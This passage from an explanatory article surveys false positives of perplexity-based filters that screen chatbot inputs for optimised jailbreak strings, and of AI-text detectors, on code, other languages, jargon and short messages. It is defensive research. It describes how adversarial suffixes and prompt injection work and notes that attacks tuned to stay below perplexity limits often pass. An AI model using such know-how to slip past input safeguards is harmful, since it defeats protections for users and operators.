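# False positives of learned naturalness filters on legitimate but atypical text

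## What naturalness filters measure and when they are wrong

A naturalness filter scores how plausible a text is as ordinary human writing and flags the text when the score crosses a limit. The score comes from a learned statistical model of language rather than from handwritten rules. Companies that run chatbots can screen inputs with such a filter to catch those that an algorithm composed to manipulate the chatbot. Schools and publishers use a related kind of filter to look for machine-written text.

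Both kinds of filter also produce false positives, which are flags on legitimate text. For example, a filter might flag an error log that a programmer pastes into a chat window as an attack, or an essay that a student writes in her third language as machine-written. Filters for manipulated input mostly make this mistake on improbable text, while detectors of machine writing mostly make it on predictable text.

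### Optimised text and the weakness of fixed rules

Optimised text is text that an algorithm found by searching for words that produce a wanted effect in a model. The standard case is a string of nonsense at the end of an otherwise readable request. A chatbot that would refuse the request alone may comply when the string follows it. The string can also sit inside an email or web page that an AI assistant opens for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, includes an example from its tests. About half of the example is ordinary English words, and the rest is word fragments, a French word, an Indonesian word and a name from computer code. Hardly any of the items in the example are related to the ones next to them.

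Simple rules work badly on such a string. A spelling check would flag the fragments, but it would also flag surnames, code and every sentence of Indonesian, and it would pass nonsense made only of dictionary words. A ban on unusual symbols would miss the DeepMind example, which contains only letters, and would block formulas and web addresses.

A third kind of rule limits how much an attacker may edit the input. It comes from research on image recognition, where an attack traditionally counts only if the change to the picture is too small for a person to notice. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that this makes little sense for chatbots, because no human checks the inputs. An attacker gains little by hiding the change and can add as much text as the model accepts. An input filter also can't count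 edits, because it has no original version to compare with. The nonsense string differs from ordinary text because its words do not follow from one another, and measuring that takes a model of which words usually follow which.

### Tokens, language models and perplexity

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. In practice, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed inventory, and a program called a tokeniser splits the text into them. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter for enciphered prompts that relies on how this inventory is built. A string gets its own token only if it occurs often enough in the tokeniser's training data, so a common English word is usually one token, while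 enciphered text breaks up into many short ones.

To find the probability of a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, simply because every factor is below one, so a raw probability would make any long letter look suspicious. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ it is

PPL = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

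The surprise of a single token is −log P, which is close to zero for a token that was almost certain and large for one that was very unlikely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so less predictable text has higher perplexity. If every token in a text has probability 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and the text is as hard to predict as random draws from ten equally likely tokens. If each token had probability 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and at 0.001 it would be 1,000.

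Many papers work with the logarithm of perplexity, which puts texts in the same order. (A reader who goes back to Jain and colleagues will find the formula once without the division by n and once with it; their filter uses the version with the division.)

Perplexity depends on both the text and the reference model, which supplies the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin warn that it is very sensitive to the tokeniser, so perplexities from models with different tokenisers are hard to compare. A perplexity cutoff that works with one reference model may be useless with another. Perplexity also does not measure whether a text makes sense to its readers. An idiomatic sentence gets a high perplexity if the reference model learned from little text of that sort.

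Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose a message has 180 ordinary tokens, each with probability 0.25, followed by 20 nonsense tokens, each with probability 0.001. The nonsense alone has a perplexity of 1,000, but the whole message has a perplexity of about 7, not far above the 4 of its ordinary part. Many filters therefore use windowed perplexity, which means they cut the text into short stretches, compute the perplexity of each, and judge the text by the highest. Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens, while Shi and colleagues got the best results on their emails with twenty. Windows make a short attack visible inside a long message, but they also make a part number or a pasted link stand out, and one such stretch is enough to get a page of normal prose flagged.

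### From a score to a verdict

A naturalness filter flags a text when its score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that the filter flags, and recall is the share of the texts it is meant to catch that it flags. If a filter flags 30 of 1,000 legitimate prompts and 40 of 50 optimised ones, its false positive rate is 3% and its recall is 80%. With the same scoring method, loosening the threshold to lower the false positive rate risks lowering recall too.

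Filter designers normally choose the threshold by looking at a sample of legitimate text. For example, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets it at the lowest level that lets all the original, unattacked samples through. The false positive rate on those samples is then zero by construction, so it gives little information about the rate on text outside the sample.

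To judge the score apart from any threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Classification*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positives are the texts that the filter should catch. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score ranks the texts the wrong way round. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector of machine writing had an AUROC of 0.292 on Kazakh and flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages.

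A good AUROC does not guarantee a good false positive rate either, because a filter can rank nearly all texts correctly and still have a threshold that flags far too many legitimate ones. In the same Kazakh study, detectors that the researchers had trained further on Kazakh text still ranked texts well when the human writing came from new sources, but the old threshold no longer fitted.

### Three families of filter

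The simplest filters are perplexity thresholds, which flag any text whose perplexity under a reference model exceeds a set limit. Jain and colleagues caught practically all plain nonsense strings this way, but the filters also flagged, on average, between 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts. Shi and colleagues expect the method to work only against strings that people cannot read, and some newer search algorithms produce fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared 1,012 optimised prompts, some of them fluent, with the same number of harmless prompts, chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt had an AUROC within 0.04 of 0.5 on all six models they tried. The matching makes this a deliberately hard test, and everyday traffic may be easier. The researchers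 matched perplexities because harmless traffic can also have high perplexity when it is multilingual, noisy or long.

Another family of filters consists of trained discriminators, which are classifiers that learn from labelled examples to separate natural text from optimised or garbled text, using whatever features distinguish the two. Researchers have run one of these, the "gibberish scanner" in the chatbot input-screening toolkit LLM Guard, alongside a perplexity filter. Such a classifier has no fixed direction of error, because its errors depend on the training examples and on how a new text compares with them. Shi and colleagues met a related problem when they used ShieldGemma, a model for moderating harmful content, to find hidden instructions in emails. It also flagged many harmless messages. These were spam, and Shi and colleagues suspect that they resembled the material from which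 ShieldGemma had learned to recognise violations.

AI-text detectors are the remaining family, and people use them for a different purpose, to determine whether a machine wrote a text. Optimised nonsense strings and fluent chatbot essays both come from machines but have almost nothing else in common. *DP-MGTD* (2026) divides detectors into trained classifiers and those that compute a score from a reference model. The score-based detectors rest on the assumption that machine text has lower perplexity than human text, so they usually flag text with perplexity *below* a limit.

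In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested detectors on pairs of human and chatbot answers to the same questions. When they treated high perplexity as the sign of a machine, the detector did worse than guessing, but using low perplexity instead raised the AUROC to about 0.91. They attribute this to the training of modern chatbots, which pushes them towards fluent, high-probability wording and so makes their answers more predictable than people's.

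AI-text detectors and filters for optimised text both measure typicality, or how closely a text matches what a language model expects. A perplexity threshold against attacks penalises text that is too atypical, while an AI-text detector penalises text that is too typical. According to Smirnov's *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), even trained detectors mostly amplify a measure of predictability that the underlying model already contained before detector training. Studies of AI-text detectors also provide the best evidence of bias against groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of learners' essays. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), two detectors that use token probabilities flagged more than 99% of academic texts by non-native writers.

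Smirnov also gives a formal account of why typicality is poor evidence. The right quantity for deciding between two sources is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a text is under one source divided by how probable it is under the other:

Λ(x) = P(x | AI) / P(x | human)

A perplexity score uses a proxy for the numerator of this fraction and ignores the denominator. If a chatbot is very likely to produce a certain polite, formal sentence and a careful human writer is just as likely to, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is no evidence of who wrote it. Its perplexity is still low, so the detector flags it. The same reasoning applies to optimised text, where the numerator is the probability that an attacker's algorithm would produce the text and the denominator is the probability that an ordinary user would. A line of Kazakh may have high perplexity under a mostly English reference model.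 But it is almost no evidence of an attack, because people in Kazakhstan write grammatical Kazakh sentences all the time and an algorithm that searches for nonsense strings would almost never produce one.

This suggests which texts each filter is likely to flag wrongly. Shi and colleagues expect code, web addresses and mathematics to have naturally high perplexity and therefore to cause false positives. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes more fragmented tokenisation and less stable probability estimates in non-Latin scripts and in languages with many accented letters. Smirnov found that AI-text detectors over-flag Chinese text and code as well as English prose. The entries below are expectations that still need testing. They leave out discriminators trained to detect optimised text, whose errors depend on their training examples.

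| Kind of text | Perplexity threshold (flags the improbable) | AI-text detector (usually flags the predictable) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Likely: symbols and invented names | Possible: standard, repetitive passages |
| Language other than English | Likely if the reference model learned from little of it | Uncertain: depends on the detector's model and training data |
| Learner English | Occasional: misspellings | Likely: common words, simple constructions |
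| Technical jargon | Likely: rare terms that split into many tokens | Possible: fixed formal phrasing |
| Template | Occasional: names and reference numbers in the blanks | Likely: stock sentences |

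## Why code, other languages, jargon and short messages look improbable

Attackers' nonsense strings are hard for a reference model to predict, but so is much ordinary text. The model may have learned from little similar text, the text may contain strings that nobody could guess, or the text may be too short for a stable average. The tokeniser can also move the score in either direction.

### Code, formulas and links

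In code, brackets, semicolons and keywords follow a strict grammar, while programmers choose the names of variables, files and functions themselves. To measure how much the grammar determines, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, trained neural language models on Java programs and English sentences, supplying the grammatical structure together with the words. With that structure, 23.4% of Java tokens carried no surprise, compared with just under 5% of English tokens. Most of these Java tokens were parentheses, dots and brackets.

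A model that has learned from code predicts code well, as Hindle and colleagues first showed in 2012. According to *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), they trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on software. They then used one to suggest code in the Eclipse code editor, with keystroke savings of up to 61% over the editor's own suggestions. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) calls the underlying idea the "naturalness hypothesis", which holds that software is a form of human communication and has statistical properties similar to those of natural language.

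Casalnuovo and colleagues repeated the comparison with five programming languages and three natural ones, testing each model on the kind of text it was trained on. With a neural model, the typical Java token was about 4.3 bits less surprising than the typical English one. Each bit less surprise doubles the probability, so the Java token was about 20 times as probable. Even the names in code were easier to predict than the content words of English, partly because programmers reuse names. Adding a memory of the latest 5,000 tokens to a simple model reduced the surprise of Java tokens by about 1.2 bits but did not reduce it for English. A few lines pasted into a chat window contain much less of this repetition than a whole file.

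These results hold for models trained on code, and a filter's reference model may have been trained on very little of it. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scored ordinary prompts with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained mainly on web pages. Single words and short phrases had higher perplexity, particularly when they involved code, mathematical expressions or irregular symbols. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) used 18 newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to score 2,254 files from 881 software projects with and without the programmers' prose comments. The comments raised perplexity slightly, by a median of 0% to 0.96% depending on the model. For current models, the prose in a code file is if anything a little harder to predict than the code around it. The two studies used different texts,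 and GPT-2's high perplexities were mainly on short ones, so the results don't show how much models have improved.

Perplexity also depends on the programming language. Shell, the language of terminal commands, had the highest perplexity of 14 languages under all 18 models, and Java was always among the three lowest. Kotti and colleagues found no significant relation between this order and each language's share of the training data of one model, LLaMA, although 14 languages are a small sample for this test. They suggest that languages with declared types leave fewer legal continuations at each point. With any of these models, a perplexity filter is thus more likely to flag a terminal command than a Java file.

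Even within one programming language, the score depends on whose code the model was trained on. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that n-gram models trained only on AI-written code predicted human code poorly, with perplexity around 50 for Java, just under 90 for Python and between 96 and 143 for C. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes in ten projects and found that faulty code is less predictable than correct code. This is a problem for a filter in front of a chatbot, because people often ask for help with code that does not work.

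Like code, mathematical notation has strict rules for brackets and operators but lets the writer choose the letters for quantities. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* describes an early neural network that learned to write LaTeX, which mathematicians use to type formulas. The network matched brackets correctly, although one 13-line passage began as a proof and ended as a lemma. A reference model trained on mathematics can therefore predict much of a formula's structure, but the symbols depend on the problem.

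Some strings stay improbable under any model. For example, a web address may end in a random identifier in which each character is one of 16 equally likely digits and letters, and no amount of training helps a model guess the next character. The perplexity of the identifier is 16 if the tokeniser makes each character a token, 256 if it takes two characters at a time, and 4,096 if it takes three, although the identifier's total probability is the same in all three cases. Figures in a table behave similarly, since a tokeniser that groups digits in threes has up to 1,000 possibilities for each group. The beginning of the address, the column headings and the units are easy to predict, but they don't help much if the filter uses windowed perplexity and one window falls entirely on the identifier.

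### Other languages and mixed messages

A reference model that has read little Kannada gives Kannada words low probabilities, but a Kannada message may not have a high perplexity, because the tokeniser breaks words from a rare language into many pieces, as it does with enciphered text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) drew attention to this problem, and later studies have confirmed that the same content can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages.

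Pulipaka (2026) reports an extreme case in *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages*: the tokeniser of mGPT, a model for 61 languages, averages 16.39 tokens per Kannada word, while a tokeniser built only for Kannada averages 1.59. A filter that used mGPT's tokeniser and ten-token windows would score Kannada text in pieces shorter than the average word.

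The number of pieces affects the score directly, because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose an English word is a single token with probability 0.01, which gives a perplexity of 100, and the tokeniser splits the Russian equivalent into four pieces. The model might give the first piece a probability of 0.001 and each of the other three 0.5, because some letters usually follow others. The whole Russian word then has a probability of 0.000125, 80 times lower than the English word's, but its perplexity is only about 9.5. If the model had not learned which pieces go together and gave each of the four a probability of 0.002, the perplexity would be 500. A heavily split language can therefore have a much lower or much higher perplexity than English.

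*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measures an example of the low case by running GPT-2, which it treats as an English-only model, on translations of the same sentences into four languages. The table gives the total surprise in natural logarithms, and the last column divides this total by the average surprise per token.

| Language | Perplexity per token | Total surprise per sentence | Tokens per sentence (approximate) |
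|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99.34 | 25 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 277.67 | 80 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251.00 | 100 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 248.56 | 110 |

GPT-2 gives Russian the lowest perplexity, though it has learned hardly any Russian. In a test that pairs correct sentences with incorrect ones, it gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 97% of the English pairs and 43% of the Russian ones, where guessing would give 50%. As whole sentences, the Russian ones are far less probable than the English ones. Their perplexity is low because it is averaged over tokens, and each Russian sentence is split into more than four times as many tokens, most of them short and easy to guess from the one before. A filter that used GPT-2 with one perplexity threshold for all languages would on average let these Russian sentences through more easily than the English ones.

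In the same study, Russian again had the lowest perplexity of the four languages under BLOOM, a multilingual model whose documented training data contains 0% Russian. An unfamiliar language therefore does not always look improbable. Alon and Kamfonas found higher GPT-2 perplexities for non-English words, but in short prompts, where a single unexpected piece has a large effect.

*Apples to Apples?* also compared 50 models to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data. Each model was trained on translations of the same texts into one of ten languages, with one of five vocabulary sizes. Smaller vocabularies, which split text into more tokens, gave lower perplexities whatever the language. The rank correlation between the number of tokens and perplexity was −0.93, so the ranking mostly followed the choice of vocabulary size.

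Researchers have tried to make scores comparable by dividing the total surprise by something other than the number of tokens. A common choice is bytes, the units in which computers store text. In Pulipaka's tests, this changed the ranking. A model shared by four South Indian languages had a lower perplexity than the single-language models on Telugu and Tamil, but the single-language models needed fewer bits per byte on all four languages. (The training of the shared model broke down partway, so the result is better evidence about the two measures than about the two kinds of model.)

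Dividing by bytes also distorts the score. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so Khmer text gets a larger divisor and a lower score. Dividing by characters instead penalizes Chinese, which uses few characters per sentence.

Neither method removes the influence of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, demonstrate this for bytes with models that have learned nothing. Such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the probability 1/V, so every token has a surprise of log V, and the score is

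surprise per byte = (tokens per byte) × log V

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes do not cancel. The best-scoring vocabulary has about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian, although none of these models contains any knowledge of language. Trained models' scores similarly depend on the vocabulary when researchers divide by characters. In *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), the perplexity per character of the same Central Alaskan Yup'ik text ranged from 2.89 to 3.74 across four ways of splitting it. Over ten characters, that compounds to a thirteenfold difference in probability.

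The best way to compare languages is by the model's total surprise on sentences with the same meaning. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) proposes dividing that total by the length of the English version, while *Apples to Apples?* recommends leaving it undivided. Neither method is much use to a filter, because a user's message comes without a translation. A single perplexity threshold will therefore be stricter for some languages than for others, and the amount of training data alone isn't enough to predict which.

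Many bilingual people mix two languages in one message. These studies all scored one language at a time, so they do not measure how mixing affects the score. After several English words, a language model gives most of its probability to further English words, so the first token of another language gets a low probability. If ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.2 and the first token after each switch has 0.0001, a window of ten tokens has a perplexity of 5 without a switch and about 49 with three. Nonsense strings can also switch between languages, as in the example from Shi and colleagues with its French and Indonesian words, and the switches raise their perplexity for the same reason.

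### Technical terms, names and reference numbers

Specialist writing differs from general prose in its vocabulary and in how it combines words. Casalnuovo and colleagues cite a count in which compound nouns appeared at a rate of 15.37% in technical language and 0.87% in general English. A drug name such as "hydrochlorothiazide" can raise perplexity because its first token is improbable in most contexts. The later tokens are easy to predict if the name was common in the model's training data, but otherwise each may be as improbable as the first.

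Casalnuovo and colleagues compared three kinds of specialist text with the Brown corpus, a balanced collection of general English. With their neural models, the typical token was about 4.5 bits more predictable in US laws, 3.3 bits in NASA directives and 5.1 bits in cooking recipes. Part of the gap probably comes from the variety of the Brown corpus, since science fiction and Shakespeare's plays were also about 2 bits more predictable. The rest fits the idea that people write in fixed phrases when misunderstandings could have serious consequences. AI-text detectors may therefore flag their writing as too predictable, which is the opposite of a naturalness filter rejecting text as too improbable.

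Each of these models was trained on the kind of text it then scored, so the figures describe how predictable legal or technical writing is to a specialized model. A filter usually uses a general reference model, which may predict such writing much less well. Casalnuovo and colleagues did not test medical, chemical or financial text, and their results do not extend to it. For a hospital or a bank, the useful number would be the perplexity of its own documents under the filter's model.

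Repetition within a document lowers its improbability score. A memory of recent tokens made legal text about 1.15 bits more predictable and NASA directives about 0.45 bits, but made no difference for recipes or general English. A technical term is therefore hardest to predict at its first mention. Averaging over a long contract dilutes the effect of these first mentions, but a filter that uses short windows may base its decision on the one clause that introduces several defined terms at once. Names of people and places follow the same pattern. Policy numbers, patient numbers and batch codes are even harder to predict because, like the random identifier in a web address, they can't be predicted at first mention even with domain knowledge.

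### Short messages

Averages over few tokens are unstable. Suppose that someone types a message of two tokens, the first with probability 0.0001 and the second with 0.01. The perplexity is

(0.0001 × 0.01)^(−1/2) = 1,000

which is as high as that of a nonsense string whose tokens each have a probability of 0.001. Now suppose that the person keeps typing and adds eighteen tokens with a (geometric) average probability of 0.1. The perplexity of the whole message is

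(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸)^(−1/20) = 10^1.2 ≈ 16

The first two tokens are as improbable as before, but they now make up a tenth of the average instead of all of it.

The beginning of a message is also the hardest part to predict. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and at the start there are none, so thousands of different words are possible. Kotti and colleagues avoided this problem in their code files by using the first 512 tokens, or fewer in short files, only as context and leaving them out of the score. A filter cannot do that with a five-word message, because nothing would be left to score.

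Perplexity is noisier for short messages than for long ones. Suppose that text of some kind typically has a perplexity of 10 and that the surprise of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 (in natural logarithms). If the tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of the average over n tokens is 3/√n. A message two standard deviations above the norm then has a perplexity of about 700 at 2 tokens, 38 at 20 tokens and 15 at 200 tokens. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact values will differ, but one threshold cannot be equally strict for all three lengths. Windowed perplexity brings the same noise into long texts, because each window is in effect a short message.

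Alon and Kamfonas found that many of the ordinary prompts with very high GPT-2 perplexities were very short. Some one-word messages, including "Hi", "yes", "continue" and "389", had no valid score. This is probably because the usual program scores each token given the ones before it, so a single-token message leaves nothing to average. They point out that such messages make little sense alone but are meaningful as replies in a conversation. If "389" answers a question about a room number, a filter that scores each message separately omits the question that makes the answer obvious.

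### Distance from the training data

All these cases fit one formula. Let Q be the source of some text, for example people who write in Kannada, and let P be the reference model. The average surprise of a text from Q under P is

average surprise = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

The first term, the entropy of the source, is the surprise that would remain even for a perfect model of that source. Random identifiers make it large. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by differences between the reference model and the source. It is large for Kannada if the model has read little Kannada, and for code if the model has read mostly prose. Perplexity is based on the average surprise per token, so it also depends on how many tokens the tokeniser produces.

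The reference model takes its probabilities from its training data, so the second term measures how far a source lies from that data. Neither term depends on the writer's intent. Alon and Kamfonas also scored 79 jailbreaks, which are prompts handwritten to get around a chatbot's refusals, and found low perplexities similar to those of regular text. A harmful request in fluent English can therefore have a lower perplexity than a part number that a customer copied from a washing machine.

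## What perplexity thresholds flagged in tests on ordinary prompts

Reported false positive rates for perplexity filters range from zero to about 16%. The rate depends on the reference model, the legitimate texts tested, and the texts used to choose the threshold.

### A threshold taken from short harmful requests

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters with five small chat models, computing perplexity from each model's own probabilities. They took the thresholds from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in English, most of them a single short sentence. The plain filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests, so all of AdvBench passed both filters.

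On average, the plain filter passed 93.7% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for comparing chatbots, and the windowed filter passed 91.1%. The lowest pass rate was 83.9%. The table gives the shares that did not pass.

| Reference model | Flagged by the plain filter | Flagged by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
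| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

Jain and colleagues round the share of ordinary prompts flagged to one in ten, which is closer to the windowed average than to the plain one. Alon and Kamfonas cite the same test but give roughly 7%.

The choice of AdvBench explains much of the error. If AdvBench and AlpacaEval contained the same kind of text, a new text would have a higher perplexity than all n earlier texts with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 texts is equally likely to have the highest. AdvBench has at least 100 requests, since Jain and colleagues used that many in one of their attack tests, so this probability would be at most about 1%. The average of 6.3% is too high to be due to chance, so the two collections must differ.

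A larger sample of harmful requests would not solve this. It would raise the threshold slightly, but the sample would still consist of short English sentences, and their highest perplexity gives no information about the perplexity of error logs, tables or Kannada. AlpacaEval prompts are also tidier than the messages a public chatbot receives, so the same thresholds might flag even more of its real traffic.

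With ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, the windowed filter flagged fewer instructions than the plain one because its limit was higher. That limit came from the worst windows in AdvBench, and a text's worst window is always at least as improbable as the text on average. With the same limit, the windowed filter would have flagged at least as many instructions as the plain one.

Jain and colleagues also tested attacks in which the search algorithm was set to keep perplexity low. At one setting, almost all of these attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, which gave the researchers a reason to accept the windowed filter's higher average error.

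### How windows multiply false positives

A windowed filter flags a text if any one of its windows exceeds the limit, so a long text has many chances to fail. If each window of a legitimate text exceeds the limit with probability p, independently of the others, the filter flags a text of k windows with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5% and k = 40, the probability that a legitimate text fails is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. Forty ten-token windows make 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. A legitimate text ten times as long would have about an 87% chance of failing. To flag only 1% of legitimate 40-window texts, the filter would need a limit that only one legitimate window in 4,000 exceeds.

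The windows of a real text are correlated. If one window contains program code, the next one probably does too. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer texts, and fewer than 18% of texts are flagged at the same average rate per window. In the extreme case, where either all windows of a text exceed the limit or none do, only 0.5% are flagged. However, the flagged texts would then mostly be of the same few kinds, and someone who regularly pastes code would get far more false alarms than average.

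A windowed threshold also depends on the length of the texts used to set it. A harmful request of 20 tokens has only two windows of ten tokens. If the designer uses such requests to set the threshold and then applies it to pasted reports with 40 windows, the false positive rate rises even if the reports are in equally plain English.

### Seven datasets and a correction for length

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested a much wider range of legitimate text. They scored 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven datasets with GPT-2:

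| Dataset | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Tapir (instructions for training chatbots) | 116,862 |
| Open-Platypus (science and reasoning problems) | 24,926 |
| SQuAD-v2 (questions about a passage) | 11,873 |
| Python instructions | 10,000 |
| Puffin (people's messages to GPT-4) | 6,994 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 3,270 |
| DocRED (passages of several sentences) | 998 |

The comparison set contained 1,407 prompts optimised with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a search algorithm that improves a nonsense suffix by swapping tokens. Nearly 90% of these had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts, chiefly short ones with code, symbols or foreign words, had perplexities ten times as high as the optimised ones.

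Alon and Kamfonas compared filters by their F2 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, with recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The F2 score equals 5C / (5C + 4M + A), where C is the number of attacks caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms. One missed attack lowers the score as much as four false alarms. The single threshold with the best F2 score was 997. On the test data, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% and a threshold of 400 scored 83.3%.

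They then trained a gradient-boosting classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Length helps because an optimised prompt consists of a complete request plus a long suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are only a few tokens long. The classifier can learn to pass a short message even if it is very improbable. The classifier raised the F2 score to 94.2%.

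The F2 score leaves out the number of legitimate texts that passed, so it is not a false positive rate. But Alon and Kamfonas also report scores without the handwritten jailbreaks, which makes it possible to estimate the number of false alarms. The test data contained about 26,200 ordinary prompts, 359 optimised prompts and 23 jailbreaks. The estimates for the two thresholds assume that both missed every jailbreak, as the classifier did.

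| Filter | F2 score | Optimised prompts caught, of 359 | Ordinary prompts flagged, of about 26,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 400 | 83.3% | Nearly all | About 250 (1%) |
| Threshold of 1,000 | 87.2% | About 335 | About 50 (0.2%) |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 355 | About 1 |

These rates are surprisingly low for a paper that warns of a high false positive rate, probably because of the mix of datasets. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from Tapir, while only 4%, or about 1,050 of the test prompts, were people's own chat messages. If all 250 false alarms at the threshold of 400 had been on those messages, the filter would have flagged nearly a quarter of them. The real share must be lower, because other datasets also contained improbable prompts, but it could still be much higher than the overall rate of 1%.

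The correction for length is also untested on some important cases, since none of the seven datasets is a collection of prompts in another language. A 60-token paragraph in a language that GPT-2 barely knows could have a perplexity of 2,000, and so could an optimised prompt of the same length. The classifier receives only length and perplexity, so it can't tell the two apart. The same applies to a long error log or a pasted table of part numbers. The correction can therefore prevent false positives on very short messages, but not on long ones that are improbable throughout.

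The correction also depends on how long the attacks are. All the optimised prompts in the test came from one algorithm, which started each search from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks. Jain and colleagues tested attacks that also tried to keep perplexity low, and found that ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for twenty-token suffixes. If attackers switched to shorter suffixes, defenders would have to retrain the classifier to flag shorter texts, and it would then wrongly flag more of the short ordinary ones.

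### Thresholds fitted to the traffic

A threshold works better if it is set on the same kind of text that the filter will receive. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) did this for seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. For each task, it set a threshold that flagged at most one of 100 clean texts. On further clean texts, the plain filter flagged between 0% and 3%, depending on the task, with an average of 1.6%. The windowed filter flagged between 0% and 4%, with an average of 2%.

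These averages are about what one would expect from samples of 100. If a threshold flags exactly one text in 100, a new text from the same source has roughly a 1% to 2% chance of exceeding it. The remaining error therefore mostly reflects the small samples, and there is no sign of the mismatch that affected AdvBench. However, the filters caught few of the attacks, which were instructions in readable language. The plain filter missed at least 77% of them on every task.

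A filter can also use one threshold fitted to many kinds of text. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues replaced the neural reference model with a table of how often each token follows each other token. They built the table from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, encyclopedia text, scientific papers, Reddit posts, programming forum questions and code. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of held-out text from these sources passed. On a separate set of varied instructions, 99.9% also passed, a false positive rate of about 0.1%, compared with 6% to 9% for the AdvBench thresholds.

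The limit was a perplexity of 38,276 over windows of eight tokens. It is so high partly because the table considers only one preceding token, so it is not comparable with limits for neural models. Even this limit stopped the standard versions of two attacks that search for nonsense strings. But when Boreiko and colleagues adapted the stronger attack to stay below the limit, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. The filter therefore had a low false positive rate but gave little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

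Real chat messages are harder to separate from attacks than these instructions. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used 5,000 English requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and took only the first message of each conversation. It set the limit for each model at the perplexity that one request in ten exceeds:

| Reference model | Perplexity exceeded by 10% of requests |
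|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 245 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 304 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 378 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 536 |

The thresholds were chosen to give a false positive rate of 10%, which suits a test of attacks but would be far too high for a chatbot. The table also shows that the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the model, since a threshold of 400 would flag more than 10% of these requests with Qwen2.5-7B and fewer than 10% with the other three. Even the strict thresholds did not stop the paper's new attack, whose prompts had average perplexities between 44 and 105.

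A threshold borrowed from other work can fail. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) took perplexity thresholds of 400 and 1,000 from an earlier study and applied them to prompts for image generators. At 400, the filter flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, or more often. At 1,000, it flagged few harmless prompts but missed more than 80% of the harmful ones.

### The test on emails for Gemini

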